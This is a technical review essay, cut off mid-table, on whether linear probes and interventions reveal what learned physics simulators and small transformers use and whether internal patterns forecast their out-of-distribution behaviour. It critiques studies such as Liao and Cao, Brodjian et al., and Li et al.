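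Liao and Cao anticipate the objection that they have only relabelled one fact. They reply that the activations, the probe and the edit are identical in both tests, so the difference in τ cannot be a property of the representation. They are right, and this shows that readability and use are different things, but it doesn't show that training a simulator for a different purpose would change how it uses energy to predict the next state. One could test that by training two simulators to predict the next state, rewarding one of them for reporting energy as well, and comparing τ for their next-state predictions.

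The wave networks come closer to such a test because their training objectives did differ. The objective had a large effect on what these networks encoded, with a probe R² of 0.13 for one and 0.99 for the other. Liao and Cao call the difference between the two τ values the deployment gap and also use it to predict OOD accuracy across twelve models.

### Quantities that are affine in the output

Liao and Cao propose a rule for when a quantity will appear to affect next-state prediction. If the quantity is affine in the output, meaning that it equals a weighted sum of the output coordinates plus a constant (φ = a·y + c), overwriting it moves the prediction for a purely algebraic reason, so they regard the result as confounded. Total momentum is an example, since it is a weighted sum of the velocities that the simulator predicts. If the quantity is a nonlinear function of the outputs with no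 linear part over the data, such as the pendulum's energy, the rule predicts a τ of zero.

For momentum in the wave system, τ was −0.71. For momentum in a system of two bodies joined by a spring, the paper gives −1.02 in one place and −0.69 in another. A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so −1.02 is either an error or a different measurement, perhaps a slope.

In what they call their decisive test, they trained a head on the spring system to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function of the momentum P, and τ rose from a negative value to 0.60. They attribute the change of sign to the nonlinearity, which breaks the affine relation. But their summary table lists a τ of 1.00 for an output trained on momentum itself. So τ seems to have become positive because they replaced the next-state prediction with an output trained on momentum.

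The other half of the rule also has a problem, because τ can be zero even when a network depends completely on energy. For example, a simulator might store the energy and the direction of motion and calculate the velocity from them. Raising the stored energy makes a pendulum swing faster in either direction, so its velocity increases when it swings right and becomes more negative when it swings left. Over a symmetrical set of swings these changes cancel, and both τ and the slope are zero.

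Liao and Cao say that the edit changes the prediction no more than a random edit would, but they report slopes and correlations, in which changes of opposite sign can cancel. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, would be a better test. Their conclusion may still be right for the pendulum, since a network that receives the angle and velocity can predict the next state without using the energy.

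### When one direction is not enough

An edit can also fail because the network stores a quantity more than once. Suppose one activation equals the energy, another equals the energy plus a little noise, and the network computes its output from the noisy one. A probe will put nearly all its weight on the exact copy. Overwriting that copy doesn't change the output, even though the network depends on energy.

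Liao and Cao found signs of this redundancy. When they widened a pendulum network from 8 to 64 hidden units, the probe's R² stayed at about 0.98, but τ for the output trained on energy rose from 0.61 at width 8 to a peak of 0.70 at width 16, then fell to 0.19 at width 64. They conclude that their positive values underestimate how much the network uses what the probe reads. Their zeros may also underestimate it for the same reason, although the test with 16 directions makes redundancy a less likely explanation for the pendulum.

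Redundancy can be extensive in larger models. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports an attempt to change the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2-L, a large video model, to 90 degrees. Edits along one to five probe directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees, while edits along 20 reduced it from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. A separate probe measured these errors, so they show how widely the model spreads the information but not whether its predictions use it. The probe may also find a poor direction to edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour directions that don't work as interventions. Liao and Cao did use such a penalty.

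One way to check a weak effect is to replace the whole latent state with the donor's. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this as a reference for edits to language models. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of overwriting perpendicular directions add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. In the two-activation example, replacing (1, 3) with (4, 2) raises the output h₁ − h₂ by 4, and all of that increase comes from the direction perpendicular to the sum direction.

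A strong effect can mislead, as a missing one can. Changing a single direction can move the output more than replacing the whole state does, if the other directions counteract the change. In one small language model, a direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as replacing the whole state did. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion, in which a direction combines two activations: one that varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and one that is connected to the output but normally stays at zero. Overwriting this direction pushes the second activation away from zero and changes the output, although the network never uses that route on real inputs.

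### Comparing an edit with the right answer

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) used a stricter score that avoids the cancellation problem. They trained transformers with about 25 million parameters to predict the next observation in environments with known rules. They then changed one thing in the true state, calculated what the environment would show next, and tested whether an edit to the model's latent state produced the same prediction.

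Brodjian and colleagues' first environment is the board game Othello. A legal move must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then flip to the player's colour. Moves in the training games were sampled uniformly from the legal moves, so the ideal prediction gives each legal move the same probability. An edit flips the colour of one token. The researchers also trained models on three simpler games. In two of them, players may place a token anywhere next to one of their own; one of these games has flipping and the other doesn't. The third keeps the standard placement rule but has no flipping, so a token's colour depends only on the cell it occupies.

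In Rayworld, their second environment, two discs move at constant velocity in a plane. An observer casts 128 rays into the scene, and each frame is a row of 128 brightness values. The only depth cues are the number of rays a disc covers and one disc hiding the other. An edit moves one disc to a random new position. Some versions use fewer rays and larger discs.

Brodjian and colleagues compared three ways of editing the latent state. Pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target value. Gradient steering takes 100 small steps that bring a nonlinear probe's reading closer to the target. The inverse map is a network trained to do the reverse of a probe: it produces a latent state from the true state, and its output replaces the entire latent vector at one layer. They fitted all the probes and maps to ordinary pairs of true and latent states,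 with no examples of successful edits.

Their main score is

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_new is the distance from the edited prediction to what the environment would show after the change, and d_old is the distance to what it would have shown without the change. Both are measured only over the rays or board cells that the change should affect. The index is 1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the prediction still matches the old state. A second score, Edit Fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over the whole output. An edit counts as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25. The table gives the index, with the fidelity in brackets.

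| Environment | Linear probe skill | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | 0.82 (0.70) | 0.83 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.62) |
| Othello, adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | 0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | 0.66 (0.49) |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |
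| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.66) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | 0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | 0.81 (0.77) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in bins | 0.926 | 0.51 (0.30) | 0.60 (0.54) | 0.91 (0.75) |

Probe skill is R² for continuous quantities and the equivalent reduction in errors for categories. In the Othello game where every edit fails, probe skill is perfect, even for an untrained network. Poor prediction does not explain the failures either, because every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the best possible one.

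In Rayworld, the model's latent state controls where the disc appears, but the linear probe's directions do not. A full-strength pseudoinverse edit changed the probe's output to exactly the new position, yet the disc in the predicted frame did not move. The inverse map succeeded in the same model. Brodjian and colleagues also ran the model on the full history of the edited world and copied its latent state at one layer, which gave an index of up to 0.91. Testing only the pseudoinverse edit could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the model encodes position without using it.

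The inverse map doesn't necessarily reproduce the original latent state. On standard Rayworld, it explained only 34% of the variance at the layer where its edits worked best. Averaging the latent states of the ten most similar training examples was less effective, with an index of 0.33, so the map does more than retrieve similar training examples.

### What the Rayworld model computes instead

Brodjian and colleagues passed the latent state after each of the model's eight blocks directly through the model's output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after block 3, and most of the frame after block 5. The inverse map also began to work at block 3 and reached nearly its best score by block 5. They infer that the model shifts its recent frames and gradually builds the next one, without forming a separate list of positions. They also infer that the inverse map produces a partly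 built frame.

This would explain why probes can read positions that they cannot edit. A probe can compute a disc's position from a picture of the disc. But moving the disc requires darkening some pixels and brightening others, and which ones depends on where the disc starts and ends, so a fixed direction for "further right" cannot work for every disc. Sorting positions into bins that match the disc's appearance made editing by probe more successful, which fits this explanation.

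In the standard Othello model, by contrast, pseudoinverse edits and the inverse map were most effective after blocks 4 and 5, and poor from block 6 onward. Prediction loss hardly changed when Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two blocks from reading earlier moves, but it rose much more when they started this restriction at block 5 or earlier. The model seems to work out the board state in its early blocks and then use it to calculate the legal moves.

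### Boards that no game could produce

Flipping one token can create a board that no legal game reaches. If such an edit fails, the reason might be only that the model has never encountered a board like that. Brodjian and colleagues therefore searched possible games to find which edited boards were reachable.

Under the standard rules, 441 edits led to reachable boards and 555 to unreachable ones. The inverse map's index was similar for both, at 0.83 for reachable boards and 0.79 for unreachable ones. With adjacent placement and flipping, the gap was larger, with indices of 0.78 and 0.61. In the games without flipping, the number of moves fixes how many tokens of each colour are on the board, so changing one token's colour always gives an unreachable board.

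For the game with adjacent placement and no flipping, one experiment changed two tokens of opposite colours, which keeps the totals the same. Edits made with the inverse map had an index of 0.88 and a fidelity of 0.78 on reachable boards. On unreachable boards the index was 0.65, but the fidelity was only 0.08, so the edit damaged the rest of the prediction. Editing by probe failed on both kinds of board.

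Unreachability was not the only obstacle in this game. An inverse map fitted only to the move where the edit was made successfully changed single tokens, with an index of 0.86, even though all these boards were unreachable. At nearby moves, the same map worked when the same player was about to move and failed when it was the other player's turn.

### The least a model must remember

Brodjian and colleagues explain their results through causal states, an idea from the theory of prediction. A causal state is a group of histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same one if

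P(future observations | x, future inputs) = P(future observations | x′, future inputs)

for every possible series of future inputs, such as camera viewpoints. To predict as well as possible, a model has to know which causal state it is in, but it needs no further detail about the past. In Othello with standard placement and no flipping, the cell determines the colour, so the model can predict perfectly without representing colour separately. Flipping a colour then asks for a distinction that the model never needed. Under the standard rules, the legal moves depend on the whole board, and the board depends on the moves in a complicated way, so the model has more reason to represent it.

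The account also suggests that a model will be easier to edit if it must prepare for more possible futures, because it then has to keep more of the true state. Brodjian and colleagues retrained Rayworld models so that each had to form its latent state before receiving the next frame's viewpoint, then draw the frame from that state alone. With 8 rays, the index rose from 0.21 to 0.55 for pseudoinverse edits and from −0.07 to 0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, it rose only to 0.20 and 0.14, well short of success. As they had predicted, the improvement disappeared when they let the 8-ray model read its whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

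Causal states specify which information a model must keep, but not how the model stores it. In another version of Rayworld, each disc fades smoothly towards its edges, so even a tiny movement changes the frame. Different positions lead to different futures, and the causal state should be nearly as detailed as the true state. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.96 in this version, but pseudoinverse edits had an index of −0.09. The model must have kept the positions, but edits along the probe's directions still couldn't change them. Withholding the viewpoint may have helped mainly by changing how the model stored the information.

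All these models share one architecture and size, so other kinds of simulator may behave differently.

### Edits that do change predictions

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports more success with probe directions in simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang studied IRIS, a transformer that predicts images as sequences of 16 tokens, and DIAMOND, a diffusion model. In Breakout, linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99 in both.

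Zhang reports edits only for IRIS on Breakout. Zhang shifted the activations in one layer along each probe direction and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted token probabilities changed. The size of this change correlated with the size of the shift at 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. For shifts of the same size, the change was about 16 times as large along the paddle direction as along the ball directions.

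These correlations are weak evidence that the model uses the positions. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the shift along any direction that affects the output. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so shifts along a direction unrelated to the ball could produce the same correlations. Zhang reports no comparison with a random direction and does not test whether the predicted ball moves to the intended place.

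*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) provides a better test of using a probe to edit activations, in video diffusion models. It takes random seeds for which a model generates an object rolling left, pushes the activations along the probe's direction for rolling right, and counts how often the motion reverses. On every model tested, this reversed the motion in more videos than pushing along the leftward direction or prompting for rightward motion did. Left versus right was the simplest target for which the edits worked, so the result may not extend to quantities such as speed.

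An edit that changes the next prediction may not last through a rollout. In standard Rayworld, an inverse-map edit had an index of 0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 one step later. The transformer rereads the original frames at every step, and they still show the disc on its old path. When Brodjian and colleagues also used the inverse map to rewrite the earlier frames, the disc stayed on its new path in rollouts of 15 steps.

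A recurrent network carries its latent state forward from step to step, so a single edit can have a longer effect. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with 192 hidden activations on trajectories of two colliding objects, including some in which one object's velocity suddenly changed. They found the directions for their edits by comparing hidden states with and without the change, instead of fitting a probe. One edit along four directions redirected a 12-step rollout, and this worked in at least two of three newly trained networks, the standard they had set in advance. Edits to an object's position failed the controls that tested whether an edit changed only its target.

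## Can internal patterns forecast behaviour on unseen inputs?

Among studies of learned simulators, Liao and Cao make the most direct claim that an internal measurement can forecast OOD behaviour. A linear probe read the relevant quantity from all twelve of their trained models with an R² of 1.00, but under new conditions six of the models had an average accuracy of 1.00 and the other six an average of 0.14. Their "deployment gap", a score based on interchange interventions, had a correlation of 0.97 with this accuracy.

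### The deployment gap

The gap compares how closely two outputs follow the same edit along the probe's direction: the model's own output, and a head that Liao and Cao train on the frozen activations to output the quantity. The measure is again τ, the correlation between the change in an output and the difference in the quantity. The gap is

γ = τ(head) − τ(model's own output)

The gap is 0.98 for their pendulum simulator, which they say encodes energy without using it. They likewise advise other researchers to take a large gap together with a high R² to mean that the quantity is "represented but not used".

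In the twelve-model test, Liao and Cao interpret the gap in the opposite way. The six models that coped with the new conditions had an average gap of 0.66, and Liao and Cao say these models base their predictions on the quantity. The models that failed had an average gap of −0.13. Liao and Cao say these models stored the quantity but predicted from a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. On this interpretation, the pendulum simulator, whose gap is 0.98, should depend on energy more than the six successful models depend on their quantity.

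The formula fits only the first reading. If a model's own output follows the quantity more closely, the second term rises and the gap shrinks. The heads should follow the edit to some extent in all twelve models, since each head learns to output a quantity that a probe can read perfectly. A negative gap would then mean that a failing model's own output followed the quantity more closely than the head did, which is the opposite of ignoring it. The results would make sense if the reported number were, for example, τ for the model's own output minus τ for a control, but the paper gives no such definition.

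### Twelve models in two clusters

The correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models form two clusters whose average gaps differ by 0.79. If every model in one cluster had an accuracy of 0.14, every model in the other had 1.00, and the gaps within each cluster varied with a standard deviation of 0.10 for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the correlation across all twelve models would still be 0.97. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a larger gap goes with better accuracy among models that succeed only partly.

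Telling the two clusters apart would still be useful. If Liao and Cao trained all twelve models alike and chance decided which ones failed, an unrelated score would have only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six successes above all six failures. But they don't explain how the clusters arose, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe the task, the shortcut or the new conditions. If the successful models were trained on different data, in which the shortcut was unreliable, the gap may only reflect a difference the researchers introduced.

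The comparison with probes is not very informative either. Every model has the same R², so a probe score could not have correlated with anything in this test. Liao and Cao do not compare the gap with other scores that are easy to compute, such as the error on familiar data. They also use the gap to predict the accuracy of the model's answers, so even a sound result would not show whether the gap forecasts rollout error.

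A shortcut also makes it harder to find the right direction to edit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no other doctors or men. On those data, a neuron that responds to doctors behaves exactly like one that responds to men. Similarly, if the shortcut and the quantity always agree in training, a probe's direction may combine the two, in which case an edit will change both. Inputs on which they disagree would show whether it does, but using inputs from the new conditions would turn the forecast into a shift test.

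### What a replication would need

In a convincing replication, researchers would choose the formula and decide whether a high or low value predicts failure before measuring OOD behaviour. Lee and colleagues ask the same of any forecast based on representation geometry, because several geometric explanations can fit the same failure after the fact. Researchers would also need to describe the new conditions fully. *Position* (2026) argues that such tests should preserve the mechanism a researcher claims to have found while breaking competing shortcuts.

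The models should share one training recipe, differ only in their random seeds, and have OOD errors spread over a range. Twelve models are too few, because with six in a cluster, a correlation within that cluster would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Researchers would also need to choose any threshold on some models and test it on others, and to compare the gap with simpler predictors.

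Someone could train several hundred pendulum networks on small swings, measure the gap on those swings, and compare it with the rollout error when the pendulum starts at 60 or 90 degrees. This would take little compute. Liao and Cao trained about a hundred networks for their experiments on pendulums and other systems. Each had fewer than 100,000 parameters and took seconds to minutes to train on an ordinary processor.

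### Counting or nesting

A much larger experiment with the same aim used strings of parentheses instead of a physical system. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label each string true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, with every training string satisfying both or neither. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

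The OOD test consisted of 1,000 strings such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model rejects, so 100% means the model follows the nesting rule and 0% means it follows the counting rule.

All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Changing only the random seed could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Depth also mattered, as none of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule and 61 of them accepted every OOD string.

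Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads. A head assigns a weight to each position in the string and combines information from the positions in proportion to these weights. They examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. They call a position a violation if the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones up to that point, as at the third position of "())(". A head tracks violations in a string if one threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions, whichever group gets the larger weights. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

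Li and colleagues predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. This is a true forecast, because the search for such heads needs only familiar strings. Half of those strings satisfy neither rule, so they contain plenty of violations for a head to track. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had an OOD accuracy above 50%, meaning that they leaned towards nesting. Of all the models in this group that leaned towards nesting, 68% had such a head.

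They also tested forecasts on models they had not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The attention statistics, such as the largest weight a head assigns, are general measures defined without reference to the nesting rule.

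| Predictor | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models came from the same mixture of settings as the rest, forecasts from the training settings alone were better than forecasts from the models' internals. The second column seems to show the opposite, but mostly because of how the test works. All the models in each held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, and width had no significant effect on the rule, so the training settings could hardly have scored above chance. The useful result in that column is the heads' score of 0.73, which shows that they can distinguish between models trained with the same settings, though with many mistakes.

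A third rule shows how a forecast from familiar data can miss a failure. Eighteen one-layer models accepted OOD strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it only on familiar inputs. All 18 models were trained without weight decay, which may otherwise remove such leftovers. The models' answers to familiar strings would not have revealed the rule, and Li and colleagues report no internal sign of it.

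### From parentheses to questions

In a second test, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the "does" of the main clause to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead will begin its question with "Doesn't". The training sentences were consistent with both rules, and the models differed almost only in their random seeds.

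The predictor was whether a model had a head in its first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the correct rule on OOD sentences, and those models made up 85% of all that favoured it. These figures imply that 40% of the 20 models without the head favoured the correct rule, as did 53 of the 79 models overall (67%). The head is informative, but 76% is only nine percentage points better than predicting the correct rule for every model. The head's AUROC was 0.76.

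### Removing the predictive pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use their hierarchical heads by forcing every head in the parentheses models to attend evenly to all earlier positions. If the heads carry out the nesting rule, the models should then accept more of the badly nested strings.

The effect depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last position is a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Making attention uniform lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads and raised it in models with sign-matching heads, although both types are about equally associated with the nesting rule. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule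 even when the pattern suppresses that rule.

However, this result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, spreading attention evenly tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. So the heads a forecaster could identify generally seemed to support the rule they predicted.

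The question-forming models are a better example of prediction without a causal role. When Li and colleagues flattened the predictive heads in the 59 models that had them, average OOD accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences did not change. Other heads may have compensated, so the test does not prove that these heads do nothing, but it does show that the forecast worked without a known mechanism.

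The parentheses models also cast doubt on causal tests that use only familiar data, and the deployment gap would have to rely on such tests. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed OOD accuracy substantially. The correlation between the two effects across models was only 0.24. An edit that barely changes accuracy on familiar inputs may therefore affect a part of the model that matters a great deal on new ones.

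### Checking one answer at a time

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) defend the causal approach in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct after the prompts changed.

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to name the person who appears only once in a short text. If Anna and Ben are working at a shop and Ben decides to give someone a book, the right answer is Anna. A simple algorithm works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies that name. To find where the model stores "first" or "second", they trained a projection to pick out a part of the activations that, when swapped between two prompts, changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. This is an interchange intervention whose directions are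 learned by training on the swaps rather than taken from a probe. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses the stored position to check a new answer. Say the model answers "Anna", the first name. Huang and colleagues copy the stored position from this prompt into a familiar prompt about Carl and Dora, to which the right answer is "Dora". If the new prompt produced a normal "first", the model should now answer "Carl". They repeat the swap with k familiar prompts:

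score = (number of swaps that give the expected answer) / k

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way, and so is more likely to be wrong.

The second method, value probing, avoids the repeated runs. A linear classifier learns from familiar prompts to tell the stored values apart. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If the stored value lies halfway between "first" and "second", the score is about 0.5. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and hard to collect.

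Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own output) and with a correctness probe. The probe learns from labelled examples to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions of the score.

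| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? A different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears once? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Worked examples from a single country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions. A misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
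| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter. A reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested. Value probing was less dependable, and for cities and names it did worse than plain confidence. Good results on familiar data can also mislead. On the task with names, the correctness probe's AUROC was 0.822 for familiar prompts but 0.607 for Chinese names, and it fell below chance when the task was reworded.

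The city task gives the best evidence that counterfactual simulation keeps working under larger shifts. Huang and colleagues took the worked examples from one country at a time, from a set of seven. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of the answers right, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the AUROC for confidence was only 0.739. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.932 with the Vietnam examples and 0.931 with the Suriname examples.

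These methods can give warnings only at runtime, because they need the activations that the new prompt produces. They can flag an answer about two Chinese poets as doubtful, but they can't predict in advance that Chinese names will be a problem.

### Must a predictive feature be causal?

Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compare models, so a pattern only has to appear in the same training runs as the rule, whether or not it helps carry out the rule. They draw an analogy to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations alone. Huang and colleagues compare different answers from the same model, so a useful score has to vary from input to input with whatever makes an answer right or wrong. Features that the model uses to produce the answer are natural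 candidates.

In Huang and colleagues' results, causal features are usually, but not always, the better predictors. The fairest comparison applies the same correctness probe to the causal features and to background features outside them. Of the ten changes tested, the causal features did clearly better on seven, about equally well on two, and worse on one, with an average AUROC of 0.78 against 0.68 for the background features. They did worse on the reworded version of the task with names, scoring 0.665 against 0.749. For Chinese names, the probe on causal features reached 0.806 and counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, so the swapping procedure accounts for part of the method's success.

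A feature's causal role isn't enough to make it a good predictor either. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly controlled the model's answer but poorly predicted whether it would be correct OOD. They suggest that the model computes these features easily, whether or not its final answer is right. The angle is a similar feature in a pendulum simulator. Any network that predicts the motion well must use the angle, so finding that a network uses it doesn't help predict whether that network will fail at 90 degrees.

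A feature's causal role and its predictive value therefore do not imply each other. But if a predictive feature is also causal, that is a reason to expect its predictions to hold in new circumstances. If a new training method produced hierarchical heads in models that count, Li and colleagues' forecast would fail, and nobody would know until they tested the models on OOD strings. Lee and colleagues go further. They hold that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that the analysis of attention fails all three standards. The experiments with parentheses and questions are counterexamples to their judgement on prediction, at least for small models.

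### From rules to physical laws

No one seems to have published an attempt yet to use this method to forecast which law each of many simulators will follow in rollouts outside its training range. Several conditions would have to hold for it to work there.

The first difficulty is that a simulator can be wrong by any amount. Most of the transformers Li and colleagues trained came close to one of a few rules, so it made sense to look for a sign that is either present or absent. Pendulum networks, by contrast, could learn the acceleration −(g/L)(θ − cθ³) with any value of c. For swings of up to 10 degrees, networks with c equal to 0, 1/12 and 1/6 differ by at most about 0.5%. At 90 degrees, their accelerations are respectively 57% too large, 25% too large and 7.5% too small. A sign that a network has learned some nonlinear law would not distinguish the last two, so a useful forecast would have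 to estimate c.

Failure in latent rollouts is also a matter of degree. *LeHami* (2026) compares rollouts with the latent states of the true frames using four ratios, including one for how far apart rollouts from different starting frames remain and one for how widely their states spread. Each ratio is 1 if the rollout keeps the true geometry and lower if it contracts. All four ratios were below 1 in every environment for both unconstrained predictors in the study. Forecasting failure in such models would require predicting how much a rollout will contract.

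The familiar data must also activate the parts of the network that affect its behaviour on unseen inputs. The familiar strings contained violations for the hierarchical heads to track. A pendulum network trained on small swings, however, may have hidden units that output zero below 30 degrees and affect its predictions only at larger angles. Their activations on familiar swings are all zero, so they can't be used to predict what these units will do at 90 degrees. The units' weights might help, but Li and colleagues' forecasts use only attention patterns.

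A different weakness of counterfactual simulation is that it assumes an answer is probably right if the model produced it in the usual way. This is reasonable for the changes Huang and colleagues chose, which leave the correct method for the task the same. A change in a simulated scene's appearance is similar. If a red bob disturbs the stored angle, swapping that angle into familiar scenes could reveal the problem. But a pendulum network that has learned the linear rule computes its prediction at 90 degrees exactly as it does at 10. The prediction is wrong because the linear rule doesn't hold at 90 degrees, but it would still pass the check.

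The swaps may be difficult in simulators. In Rayworld, moving the latent state along a probe's directions did not move the disc, so a failed swap would not necessarily mean a wrong prediction. Physical quantities are also continuous, so a researcher would need to decide how closely the edited prediction must match the expected one.

If a forecast identified the law a network had learned, it could be more useful for rollouts than an error score. For example, if a pendulum network is known to follow the linear rule, one can calculate how far its rollout from any starting angle will get ahead of the real pendulum with each swing. This works when the latent state is the physical state and the learned law is the same everywhere. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on which states the rollout reaches because of the model's errors, and how fast small errors grow has to be estimated separately.

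In *Biased Dreams* (2026), two types of model behaved differently in rollouts of a simulated running robot that started from unfamiliar states. A model that predicts joint positions and velocities directly became unstable. In a recurrent model with a learned latent state, the rollout drifted back towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well, through transitions that need not be physically accurate. The study selected these individual rollouts for display, so they don't show how common either behaviour is. If such drift is common, a score like value probing could rise during a rollout because the latent states look increasingly familiar, even as the predicted motion becomes less accurate.

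## How far does the training objective decide OOD behaviour?

Engineers choose a simulator's training objective before any activations exist to examine, so a forecast based on the objective alone would take less work than any probe or intervention. The objective could change what the latent state represents, how the simulator behaves under new conditions, or both. Evidence that the representation changed does not establish that OOD behaviour changed too. Weight decay, for example, raised reverse R² in Kutluozen and colleagues' networks but hardly improved probe accuracy outside the training range.

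### Predicting latent states or observations

LeWorldModel learns to predict the next latent vector, while many other simulators learn to predict the next observation. If a camera films a robot arm in front of a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts the image has to predict the leaves too. It can't predict exactly where each leaf will go, so under a squared-error loss the best prediction is a blurred average, and the leaves keep adding to the loss however well the model predicts the arm. A model that predicts latent states can avoid this because the encoder produces the target as well as the input. If the encoder discards the leaves, they no longer affect the loss. But it may also discard something a planner needs.

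Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, express this trade-off as a bound on planning. In outline, for a plan of T steps and a latent state of k numbers, it is

regret ≤ 2 T c √(A(k) + S(k, n))

Regret is the gap between the best plan's probability of reaching the goal and the chosen plan's. A(k) is the part of the relationship between current and next observations that k numbers cannot capture. S(k, n) is the error from having only n training examples. The term c depends on how often different states occur. A larger k lowers A but typically raises S. Cui and colleagues treat observation prediction as the extreme case, with A at zero and S at its largest. The theory therefore favours latent prediction when data are limited and a few numbers capture everything the actions affect.

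The proof needs an extra loss term that penalises similarity between a predicted latent state and the latent state of an unrelated observation. Cui and colleagues added this term to LeWorldModel and got one more success in 150 attempts on Push-T, one more on Two-Room and four more on the cube task, so the term seems harmless. The bound assumes that states have the same distribution in planning as in training, so it does not cover new conditions.

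The experiment by Cui and colleagues has the same limitation. A point moves in a plane, and the observation combines functions of its position and velocity with random numbers that predict nothing. Two models with the same backbone learn to predict three steps ahead, one in latent space and the other in observation space. Cui and colleagues varied the weight of the random numbers in the observation loss, which they call the noise level, and the number of decisions needed to reach the goal.

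| Decisions needed | Low noise level | High noise level |
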